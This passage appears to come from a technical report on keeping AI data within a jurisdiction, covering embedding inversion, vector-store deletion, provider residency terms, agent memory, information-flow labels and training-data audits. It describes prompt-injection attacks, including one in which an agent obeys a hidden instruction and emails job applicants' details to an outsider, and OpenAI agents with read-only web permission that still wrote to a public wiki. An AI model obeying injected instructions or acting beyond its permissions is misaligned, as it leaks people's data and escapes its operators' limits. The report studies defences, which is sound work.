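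An attacker may not need to recover the exact text to learn personal details. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) inverted the embeddings of 1,000 artificial clinical records and recovered 49.9 per cent of patients' surnames and 28 per cent of diagnoses. They recovered no dates of birth or medical record numbers, which suggests that account numbers might be fairly safe from this attack. But poor recovery can be due more to the attacker's model than to the embedding. The attack recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers adapted it to medical text.

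Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called Zero2Text, which needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings and no special training. The attacker only needs to query the embedding model, as any customer of a commercial service can.

Adding random noise to embeddings protects them but makes search less accurate. At the lowest noise level that Chakraborttii and colleagues tried, the attack's output overlapped with the original text only slightly more than generic text would, but searches found only 55.8 per cent of the correct top-ten matches. Attackers can also remove some noise before inverting the embeddings, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) concludes that simple noise isn't enough to prevent leaks.

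Encryption schemes that keep an index searchable are more promising, though they don't hide everything. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites an attack in which a server inferred how documents were related just from the path each search took through the index.

Exporting only embeddings therefore probably doesn't avoid a cross-border transfer. These results would make it hard for embeddings to pass a content test like the EDPB's. Under an access test, anyone in B who holds the embeddings and can query the embedding model may be able to obtain restricted data. It is safest to assume that an embedding falls under the same rule as its text.

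### Deleting a record from an index

Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, link each embedding to its nearest neighbours. A search moves along these links towards the closest match. Removing an embedding would break some of the links, so the software often soft-deletes the record, which hides it from searches but leaves it in the file.

Chakraborttii and colleagues put 5,000 records into ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. The database no longer returned those records, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file. The FAISS index they tested has no deletion function. They couldn't read the format of Weaviate's files, but the files grew after deletion.

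*Beyond Private Training* (2026) points out that ordinary users can't directly exploit deleted embeddings that remain on disk, because searches don't return them. The risk comes from people who can read the files, such as an administrator or someone who has stolen a backup. Under a localization rule, these embeddings are still stored in the country where the disk is located.

In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that deleted records still influence searches. They ran 270 deletion trials across five systems, and no deleted record appeared in later results. In 53 of 54 comparisons in ChromaDB, however, deleting the top result shifted the average embedding of the top five more than deleting a similar record outside the top five did. This is weak evidence of lasting influence, since losing the top result changes the top five in any system. The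 shift also remained after they rebuilt the index, as expected if the record's absence caused it.

Rebuilding an index removes leftover embeddings from the new file but not from older copies. Chakraborttii and colleagues instead encrypted deleted embeddings and destroyed the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced recovery to zero. This protects a backup only if the company encrypted the embeddings before backing them up. The key must also be erased completely, and an ordinary database deletion can leave traces of it on the disk.

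*Memory Undone* (2026) notes that deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived data as well as the index. If the company attaches a customer number to every passage, cached answer and log entry when it creates them, one request can find everything about that customer.

Outside providers delay deletion. OpenAI removes vector stores from its servers 30 days after a customer deletes them, according to its API documentation. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Google Cloud promises to erase all copies within 180 days. Neither period would meet the 24-hour deadline in India's payments directive.

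### What providers promise

A model may process a request far from where the user sent it. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an organisation that wanted its engineers to use a coding assistant through Amazon's cloud. The organisation's compliance team required the model to be run in London for every request, "not merely called from London". The newest interface had a limitation, so the project went back to an older one.

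OpenAI and Anthropic make separate promises about where they store data and where they run the model (inference). The table summarises OpenAI's API documentation, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* and Anthropic's *Data residency*, as they stood in October and November 2026.

| Service | Storage | Inference |
|---|---|---|
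| OpenAI API | Ten regions: Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the US | In the chosen region only for Europe, the UAE and the US |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The same ten regions | The same three regions, for eligible customers |
| ChatGPT Business | A chosen region, where the option is available | No regional promise |
| Anthropic API | US only | US only, or anywhere |

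A company in India can have OpenAI store its content in India, but the model may process and temporarily store that content elsewhere. Country A's law allows no temporary copy abroad, so this arrangement wouldn't be enough for the payments company. Anthropic's own API offers no location outside the US. Customers who use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud choose one of that provider's regions instead.

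Some data falls outside these promises even in a fully supported region:

- **Abuse monitoring.** OpenAI's API keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default. Customers who choose a region outside the US must get approval for stricter settings, which exclude most content from these logs. ChatGPT Business keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the US whatever region the customer picks.
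- **Supporting software.** For ChatGPT Enterprise, regional inference covers work on graphics processors. Extracting text from an uploaded PDF may happen elsewhere.
- **Caches.** OpenAI may keep partial calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours. In regions without local inference, longer caching may involve storage abroad.
- **Connected services.** Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that a service such as Slack or Google Drive processes data on its own infrastructure, wherever that is.

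The residency terms cover where data is stored and processed, but they don't promise that only staff in the region can read it. A support engineer who accesses the data from outside the region could therefore still break a transfer rule, so access by the provider's staff needs a separate check. Anthropic has a setting that turns its human review of a customer's data on or off, and OpenAI may have people review content that its safety systems flag.

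The customer also has to trust the provider to follow its own terms. Anthropic's API reports where it processed each request, but that report comes from the provider and doesn't independently prove the location. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. Those 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

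### Who can be forced to hand over the data

Even if every service runs in Country A, a foreign government may be able to order the provider to disclose the data. The best-known law of this kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored, when they receive a valid warrant or order. Congress passed the law while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails on a server in Ireland.

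A US cloud company with a data centre in A could therefore face a US order for A's records and a law in A that forbids it to comply. Providers can challenge orders that conflict with foreign law, but the Act's procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States. Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't enough by itself to justify sending personal data abroad.

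Other countries have similar powers. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which dozens of countries have joined, requires its members to be able to order people and companies in their territory to produce data they control.

Encryption helps if the provider doesn't hold the key, because the provider can then hand over only unreadable data. OpenAI lets customers encrypt stored content with their own keys, but customers have to keep those keys in a key service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all US companies. An ordinary language model also needs an unencrypted prompt to process it, so encrypting stored data doesn't protect prompts during processing.

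The payments company could avoid foreign AI providers by running an open-weight model and its own index on servers it owns in A. The model's developer would then have no customer data to disclose. But if the payments company has an office in the United States, a US court might be able to order the company itself to produce the records.

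## Keeping agent memory and tool calls inside a jurisdiction

The payments company's support assistant searches documents that staff put in its retrieval store. The company's agent also writes new data, such as conversation summaries, case plans and notes on customer preferences. It chooses which tools to call and what to send them, and it may hand part of the work to another agent. A regional endpoint determines where a single model call runs, but every transfer the agent makes afterwards needs its own check.

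### One complaint, five copies

Suppose a customer in Country A complains that a clinic's refund hasn't reached her account, and the agent takes the case:

1. The agent runs on a server in A. It opens her account record, and the software saves the conversation.
2. The conversation gets too long for the model to reread at every step, so the agent writes a summary with her customer number, the clinic's name and the amount.
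3. The agent saves a long-term note for next time: she is waiting for money from a clinic, has disputed charges before and prefers phone calls.
4. To find the payment, the agent calls a refund-tracing service in Country B and sends it her account number and the clinic's name. The service logs the request.
5. The agent asks a second agent, which checks for fraud on a server in B, whether the clinic looks suspicious. It includes the summary in its message, and the second agent saves a note of its own.

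The last two steps export restricted data, although no engineer decided to send her record abroad. The model picked the tracing service from a list of available tools, and nothing in the list ruled it out.

Deleting the conversation doesn't delete the summary, the long-term note or either foreign copy, because each is stored separately. The note may not contain her name or account number, in which case a search for them would miss it. The company can ask the tracing service to erase its log but probably can't check that it did. Erasing the foreign copies wouldn't undo the breach.

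### What agents reveal from memory

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial agents, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, by giving them the personal details of two invented people over about 3,800 conversations. On average, the memory that users could view contained about 20 per cent less than the agents had stored. Deleting all the memory greatly reduced what the agents later revealed, but all five still revealed some information.

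Some of the storage was accidental. When the researchers pasted in text that happened to contain words such as "remember", Copilot stored 25 per cent more and Claude 15 per cent more. In a separate demonstration, Gemini was able to send emails and leaked 31.9 per cent of the tested stored details to an outside recipient. An email like this to someone in Country B would be a cross-border transfer, though the study didn't look at borders.

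The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt that tells the agent what not to share. *PiSAs* (2026) tested this on agents working for several users, with no privacy instruction, a weak one and a strong one. Without memory, the agents exposed information to someone who shouldn't see it at a rate of 14.9 to 28.0 per cent, depending on the instruction. With both private and shared memory, the rate was 35.6 to 50.0 per cent. Memory also made the agents' work more complete, by 14 to 25 percentage points, so companies have a reason to want it. But even the lowest of these exposure rates is too high under a law that permits no exports.

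*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that memory without labels should be expected to leak information between sessions. The software can't tell one user's preference from a note meant for a particular group, so it can't keep them apart.

### Labels that list where data may go

Information-flow control attaches a label to each item of data, and software checks the label before the item moves. For a border rule, the label can be the set of places where the item may go. When an agent combines two items, the result may go only to the places that both labels allow:

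label(x combined with y) = label(x) ∩ label(y)

The customer's complaint has the label {A} because it may stay only in Country A. The company's refund policy has the label {A, B}. If the agent writes a summary that draws on both, the summary's label contains only the members common to both labels: {A} ∩ {A, B} = {A}. The summary therefore has to stay in A.

Now suppose the agent also reads a fraud report that a bank's contract confines to Country B. A summary based on the complaint and the report would have the label {A} ∩ {B}, which is empty, so no server in either country may hold the summary. The company would have to stop the agent from combining the two, or get permission from whoever imposed one of the limits.

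*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to people instead of places. If one document is open to Ann, Bo and Cy and another to Bo, Cy and Di, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the term "permitted flow" for the corresponding rule that a tool may send data out only if all the recipients may read it. The payments company needs labels for both places and people, since access from B can also count as a transfer.

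Labels can miss what several harmless items reveal together. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents 288 invented cases in which a sensitive connection appears only when an agent combines records from several sessions. The agent may then state the connection during an ordinary task that doesn't require it. If the company had cleared each record for B, the combined text would also be labeled {A, B}, even if Country A's law required the conclusion to stay in A.

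### Enforcing labels outside the model

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that enforces such labels in ordinary software around the model. In the refund case it would work roughly like this:

1. A tool returns the customer's record with the label {A}.
2. If that label is stricter than the label of the conversation so far, the software stores the record and shows the model only a name for it, such as "item 1".
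3. The model plans with the name, for example "send item 1 to the tracing service".
4. Before making the call, the software compares item 1's label with the service's location. The service is in B, so it blocks the call.
5. If the plan depends on what the record contains, a second model with no access to tools reads it and returns an answer. The answer inherits the record's label.

The block works whether or not the model follows instructions. Its guarantee covers data the agent sends directly, but not everything a recipient can infer. For example, if the agent contacts the tracing service only when a customer has disputed a charge, the service's operator can infer the dispute from the call itself.

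A border rule also requires checking labels before each call to a language model, because giving the record to either model is already an export if that model runs in Country B. In their basic design, Costa and colleagues treat these calls as harmless and check labels only before tool calls, though they note that the software can check earlier.

FIDES and similar systems also label data as trusted or untrusted, because an email or web page may contain instructions that hijack an agent, an attack called prompt injection. In tests on simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, 152 such attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. None succeeded once the software enforced its policies. The policies also blocked legitimate work, as the table below shows. The ordinary agent completed even fewer tasks under the same policies, about 42 per cent on a simple average of the four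 task groups.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. Its planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a complete program before any data arrives. A second model, which has no tools, handles the data, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from as the program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on multi-step professional tasks with five models. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

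Neither result covers the files an agent leaves behind. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for agents that use a shell, the text interface for running programs and handling files. FLOWSH runs each command in a closed environment and records which files and websites it reads. It combines their labels and checks the combined label before saving any changes or sending anything out. It stores the label with the file, so the restriction still applies when an agent opens that file in a different conversation weeks later. The long-term note in the refund case would need the same treatment.

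FLOWSH counts every web request as sending data, even one that only fetches a page, because the address can carry information. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but still wrote to a public wiki.

| System and tasks | Ordinary agent | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, office, travel, banking and chat tasks | 84% | 50% |
| FLOWSH, 17 office tasks, a person can approve exceptions | 96% | 88% |
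| FLOWSH, the same tasks, no exceptions | 94% | 59% |
| FLOWSH, 89 command-line tasks, a person can approve exceptions | 78% | 68% |
| FLOWSH, the same tasks, no exceptions | 78% | 62% |

The FIDES row is a simple average of the four groups of tasks. The FLOWSH results are more recent and use GPT-6.2 Sol. FLOWSH took 17 to 34 per cent longer than an agent in a permissive sandbox and used 17 to 55 per cent more tokens. When people could approve exceptions, it prompted them 1.2 times per completed office task, compared with 6.7 times for the permissive sandbox.

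User approval is a weak safeguard for a rule against cross-border transfers. An employee's approval doesn't make an unlawful transfer lawful, and Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93 per cent of permission requests from its coding agent. The company should therefore expect results closer to those in the rows without exceptions, at least for tasks that send restricted data abroad. Some of the resulting task failures would be correct, because a task that requires exporting her record shouldn't succeed.

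The policy in these tests was also looser than a border rule. It let confidential data go anywhere as long as the agent had read only trusted input, on the assumption that the user wanted it sent. The payments company would have to switch that exception off. Kim and colleagues expect this to cause more approval requests and fewer tasks completed without help.

### When agents pass data to each other

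A label is useful only if it stays attached to the data. In step 5 of the refund case, the agent pasted its summary into a message, and the second agent received plain text with no label. Even if both agents enforced labels perfectly, the second would have no indication that this text had to stay in A.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same kind of gap in teams of agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent treated text from a database as untrusted data but included it in its instructions to another. The second agent took the text as a trusted request, followed an attacker's instruction hidden in it and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps each value's history attached when it passes between agents.

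Across five models, prompt-injection attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran it separately and never with the fix. The fix lowered task success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers switched off rules about where data could go, so they didn't test jurisdiction-based restrictions, but the design would let a company apply them across the whole team of agents.

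Both agents would have to run compatible software. If another company operates the fraud agent, the payments company can't make that agent enforce an attached label, so the safe choice is to block the message before it leaves A.

Labels also carry over from one task to the next if the agent has memory, and in a strict system they can only get tighter. After the refund agent has read the complaint, the software has to treat anything the agent writes as possibly containing part of the complaint, so the agent's next report on server faults would have to stay in A too.

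Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without language models. Five simulated agents carried out tasks of 20 tool calls each. When four of the calls brought in sensitive data, the share of calls affected was about 5 percentage points higher if messages passed through a central coordinator than if agents were connected directly. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it, though the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented label creep entirely.

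For the payments company, this favours a separate agent in A. Only that agent would handle A's records, and it would start each case without the working memory from the previous one. This is also a reason not to use a coordinating agent that reads messages from both countries.

Someone will eventually have to relax a label, perhaps for a monthly count of late refunds that identifies nobody. FIDES can limit how much information gets out by restricting an answer to yes or no. But a yes or no to "Is this customer owed money by a clinic?" is still restricted data, so being short is not enough reason to let an answer cross the border.

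### Why deleting the original isn't enough

Labels can block new exports, but the company must also deal with data its agents have already stored. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) put an invented secret code in an agent's memory, created a summary that repeated the code, and then deleted the original message. One direct question then recovered the code from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in about two-thirds of cases. The question never recovered the code in matched tests where the agent hadn't received it.

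Three models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases when the memory held only its parts, in separate records, and the rule for joining them was public. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the original reduced recovery to zero, which was possible because the researchers had a complete record of which messages went into each summary. A filter that blocked the agent from saving the code again did not affect copies already in memory.

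Shorter summaries help with leaks but not with deletion. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping only key facts reduced the recovery of planted secrets by about 60 per cent. But when the researchers deleted only the original text, they could still recover about 20 per cent of the secrets from the summaries, roughly the same as if they had deleted nothing. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, deleted it or blanked out the secret. For the same experiment, Xu and colleagues quote 10 or 11 per cent still recoverable after rewriting, so deleting the summary or blanking out the secret seems safer. The deletion test covered only 50 conversation histories.

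An agent can also infer a deleted fact from records that don't state it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that revealed the secrets when combined. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. When the memory stored every message separately, the agent could still answer 57 to 60 per cent of questions about a secret after the message stating it was deleted.

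Deleting ten more messages that a language model had picked as relevant cut that figure to between 8 and 11 per cent. But the memory still contained more than the agent found. When the researchers gave the same models all the surviving evidence directly, they answered 41 to 46 per cent correctly. Across all five memory designs tested, the range was 39 to 76 per cent. A company that checks a deletion only by questioning its agent could easily conclude, wrongly, that the secret was gone.

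In *MemLeak* (2026), which tested memories containing images, tracing and deleting linked items reduced leakage from 48.7 to 12.0 per cent. A model that then looked for other images related to the deleted fact reduced leakage to 2.0 per cent, but it also flagged 21 per cent of the remaining images for removal, so a company using this method would lose a good deal of memory it was entitled to keep.

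### Removing a record from the whole system

In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues divide system-level removal into seven stages. For the refund complaint, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the company does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Confirms who wants what removed, and what it may keep | The request mentions the conversation but not the notes drawn from it |
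| Scope | Lists every system involved and which ones it can inspect | It overlooks the tracing service's log |
| Localize | Finds each copy and everything derived from it | The long-term note has no link to its source |
| Execute | Deletes or rewrites those items | A rewritten summary still mentions the clinic |
| Propagate | Updates caches, copies and other agents' memories | A server that was offline keeps the old note |
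| Verify | Inspects the stores and tries to recover the complaint | It questions the model but never opens the memory |
| Maintain | Tests again after updates and restored backups | A backup brings the complaint back |

The third stage needs a dependency record, which shows what each item came from and where it went. Xu and colleagues call the full set of items that need attention the closure:

closure = direct copies ∪ items derived from them ∪ anything that could restore either

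The symbol ∪ means "everything in any of these sets". Her conversation is a direct copy, the summary and notes are derived items, and a backup could restore them. Other records from which someone could infer the complaint belong in the closure only if the request covers them. If the dependency record has gaps, the company can't claim its list is complete. The dependency record may also reveal the data it tracks, so it would have to stay in A too.

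Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone doesn't establish that the whole system has removed something. A model that has unlearned the complaint may still read it in a note the next day. A model can also retain information that has been deleted from the agent's memory. In one medical experiment they describe, researchers removed facts from both an agent's memory and its weights. Searches of the memory no longer found the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73 per cent of the related questions correctly.

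They suggest reporting how many of the possible routes back to the data a company has tested, and how many passed. If the payments company lists ten routes, tests eight and finds seven clean, it has tested 80 per cent of the routes and 70 per cent have passed. The two untested routes might be the tracing service and the fraud agent in B. They stay on the list even though the company can't inspect them, and a "deleted" message doesn't count as a test. The percentages are only as reliable as the list, since splitting one route into five would change them without changing the system.

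No agent study in the survey tests removal from plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together. The payments company could start with a smaller test. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) hides invented private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and checks whether they reach another user's memory. The company could hide facts about invented customers in files in A, then search the memories of its agents in B.

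### From agent memory into weights

Agent data can also become training data. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), several companies had planned to train models on private messages they could reach through AI agents or similar tools. The regulator, which leads EU supervision of these companies under the GDPR, told them this would break the law, and they have committed not to do it.

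The regulator is concerned, among other things, that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know it can read their messages. Several companies have also committed not to train on health data and other specially protected information, and those talks are continuing. The statement doesn't cover cross-border transfers, and it relies on promises that the regulator says it will work to uphold.

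The same thing could happen to the complaint in Country A. If the fraud agent's operator in B trained its next model on its agents' saved notes, the customer's details could enter weights that the payments company doesn't own and can't retrain. Within its own systems, the company can reduce this risk by treating training as another way of combining data. A training set that includes even one note labelled {A} then gets the label {A}, and so does any model trained on it, unless the company can show that the model passes whichever legal test applies.

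## Proving to an auditor that data stayed within bounds

Country A's regulator may not accept the payments company's own account of where its restricted data went. An auditor could ask for evidence of four claims: that someone trained a model on the data, that nobody did, that the company removed the data from a model, or that the data never left the country. Evidence for one claim is often useless for another. For example, finding a planted record in a model shows that the model learned from the file containing it, but failing to find the record doesn't show that the file went unused.

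### Showing that someone used the data

Suppose an outside firm runs the fraud agent in Country B, and the payments company suspects that the firm has trained a model on notes about Country A's customers. The company can query the model but can't see its training data. It could try membership inference, scoring each note by how well the model predicts it and arguing that the scores are too high for a model that wasn't trained on the notes.

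Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can never be convincing because nobody can establish the test's false-positive rate. That rate is

Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x]

where x is the suspect record, f is the model, T is the score and S is the range of scores that the accuser treats as proof. The probability covers all the ways that training without x could have turned out. To estimate it, the company would have to train many models on the firm's data with x left out. It doesn't have the data, and the training runs would usually cost too much anyway.

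Many researchers instead score records that were certainly not in the model's training data. A toy example from the paper shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half of all training runs without a record x would give x a suspicious score by chance, while other unseen records never get one. An accuser who tests those other records on the existing model will measure a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for x is 50 per cent.

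Comparison records from after the training cutoff also differ from the suspect records in topic and style, a problem that undermined many earlier studies. An accuser can reduce these differences by taking both sets of records from the weeks around the cutoff, but this provides no evidence about older records. The test may also find nothing if the developer collected that source months before the cutoff.

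Another idea is to compare a published text with unpublished alternatives. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would have included Wikipedia text about him. Payment data has a similar problem, because a model that trained only on B's copy of a cross-border payment will also assign a high probability to A's copy. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes more generally that when near-copies exist, a high score may show that a model trained on something similar, but not that it trained on that exact record.

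Dataset inference combines weak scores from a whole collection and compares them with scores from a held-out collection. It can be very sensitive, as the OLMo experiment with 13 matched pairs showed. That makes the choice of held-out records more important, because with enough records a trivial difference between the collections becomes statistically significant. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found such a difference even between training posts and randomly held-out posts from a single author's blog.

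That paper's remedy is to generate synthetic held-out text and correct for the differences between it and real writing. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer a method that limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims an accuser makes. Both could make the statistics more rigorous, but neither seems to fully answer Zhang and colleagues, because the accuser still can't observe how the same model would have behaved without the data. The conformal test described earlier has a similar limit, since the other side in a dispute can argue that the controls weren't comparable.

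A developer can also disguise its training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on paraphrased texts, then ran nine membership inference attacks using the originals. The attacks became much less accurate, although the model had kept the underlying knowledge. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference isn't sufficient evidence by itself. They also point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US copyright case decided in 2025, relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. For the payments company, an email from the fraud firm's engineers might be stronger evidence than any membership inference score.

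### Planting random data in advance

The statistical objection disappears if the owner makes a random choice before anyone trains on the data. The usual way to do this is with a canary, an invented record planted so that the owner can recognise it later. The payments company could use one as follows:

1. It invents a customer and draws a nine-digit reference number for her at random.
2. It gives an independent notary a sealed record of the draw.
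3. It puts her in the file of notes on Country A's customers and nowhere else.
4. If it later suspects a model, it draws 999 other numbers in the same way and ranks all 1,000 by how probable the model finds them.

If the model never learned from the file, her real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. For a set of N possible numbers,

Pr[the real number ranks in the top k] ≤ k / N

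so a place in the top ten has at most a 1 per cent chance of being a coincidence. With five invented customers, each with her own random number, the chance that all five rank in the top tenth is at most one in 100,000. The company doesn't need to know anything about the firm's other data or how it trained the model.

The calculation fails if the number influenced anything else in the training data. A company can avoid that more easily with private records than a newspaper can with published articles, but it must keep the invented customer out of B's database too. The test also requires a way to get probabilities from the model. A positive result shows that the file, or something derived from it, reached the model, but not which real customers' notes the firm used or how it got them.

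Watermarks spread a similar signal through ordinary text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and software rewrites the text to use more green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will pick up a slight preference for green words. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have used about nine, and put the probability of this happening by chance at 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They also cite work in which researchers detected a watermark when only 5 per cent of the training text carried one.

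*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a watermarking method with a proven limit on false positives. In tests on four base models, it reliably detected fine-tuning on watermarked data, and the signal could survive light editing of the text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) has the owner write several watermarked versions of each document, publish one and keep the others private. The owner then checks whether the published versions are more predictable to a model than the private ones. The payments company could use this method on support notes but not on account numbers, which can't be reworded.

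Zhang and colleagues also accept word-for-word recovery of a long, unpredictable passage as proof, but this works only for records the model memorized well enough to reproduce.

### Showing that nobody used it

If the company has to show that its own base model in Country B learned nothing from Country A's records, the evidence has to come from the training process. Tests on the finished model can't show this, even if extraction tests recover no records and every canary ranks near the middle. A model trained on A's records with differential privacy could give the same results, and so could one that was trained on each record once and memorized few of them.

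The company can start by committing to a dataset before training. A commitment fixes the contents of the dataset so that the company can't change them later without the auditor noticing. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone changes a single character. To commit to 5,000,000 records, the company builds a hash tree:

1. It hashes every record together with a label giving its source and country.
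2. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. This is the root.
3. It signs the root and gives it to the auditor.

To check that a record is in the tree, the auditor needs the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a tree of 5,000,000 records has 23 levels (2²² is about 4.2 million and 2²³ about 8.4 million). At 32 bytes each, the 23 hashes take up 736 bytes. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with these hashes, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root.

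*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a tree like this, with each record's source, licence and preprocessing included in its hash. The trainer can also prove that the records it selected stayed within a quota for each category. A quota of zero for records labelled "Country A" would express the border rule.

If the company sorts the tree by hash, it can also prove that a record is missing. For a record whose hash starts with 7c, the company shows the auditor two adjacent entries, one starting with 7a and the other with 7f. The record would have to be between them, so it isn't in the tree. This takes at most 46 hashes. The auditor also has to verify that the tree is sorted, either by checking all of it once or by requiring a cryptographic proof.

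A proof of exclusion covers only an exact copy. If someone translates a complaint, or changes "refund" to "repayment", the new text has an entirely different hash and could be anywhere in the tree. The company could sort by customer number to catch edited copies, but that would miss any copy with the number removed. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that near-copies matter in practice. After researchers used exact-match filters to delete passages from the training data and retrained a model, it could still complete some of those passages word for word.

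Hashes of short records need protection too, because anyone can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit account numbers and see which one matches. The company should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the key in Country A.

### Proving what went into a training run

A signed root shows what data the company committed to, but the company could still train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* with what they call proof-of-training-data. In their scheme, the trainer gives the auditor a transcript with the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training, and the auditor then runs several checks.

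One check concerns the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The trainer must calculate the seed from the hashes of all the records:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the records, ∘ means joining hashes end to end, and r is a short random number that the trainer may choose. Changing one character in one record produces a different seed and a completely different order. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and afterwards invent another that fits the same checkpoints.

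The auditor can also check for temporary overfitting. In tests on GPT-2, each checkpoint fitted the data it had just been trained on unusually well, and the effect faded as training went on. If a checkpoint doesn't fit the data that supposedly produced it this well, the trainer may have made up that part of the transcript. Checking 1 per cent of the data this way, along with the seed, takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training. The auditor can then retrain any suspicious segments and compare the resulting weights.

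The main weakness for a border rule is that a trainer could secretly add a modest amount of data. The overfitting check doesn't help because the auditor can't test records it doesn't know about. Retraining a segment of the training run can reveal the addition, but only if the auditor picks the segment where the data was added.

Suppose the company trains its base model on Country B's 4,000,000 records in 4,000 updates and saves a checkpoint every 100 updates, which makes 40 segments. An auditor who retrains four segments at random does a tenth of the original computation. If the company secretly trained on records from Country A in half the segments, the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. If it put them all in one segment, the chance is 10 per cent, unless an unusually large change in the weights reveals the segment.

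Choi and colleagues don't claim that their checks are provably secure. They ran their main experiments on a model with 124 million weights and tested the overfitting effect on models with up to 1 billion. The auditor also has to see the training data. That is acceptable for B's unrestricted records, but the local adapter would require an auditor in Country A.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

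A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights involved. In principle, the company could commit to its dataset and starting weights, train, and prove that every update followed from committed records. If the proof covers every step, no other data can have affected the final weights, and the auditor doesn't have to take samples.

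The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *zkDL* (2023) proved each training step in under a second for a network with 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for the image model VGG-11. They consider proving every step of a large language model's training impractical with current techniques.

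Proving the training of a small adapter is more realistic. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, did this for low-rank adapters on models with up to 13 billion weights, using one Nvidia A100 GPU:

| For one training step on one record | Llama 3.2 3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the proof | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Computing the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
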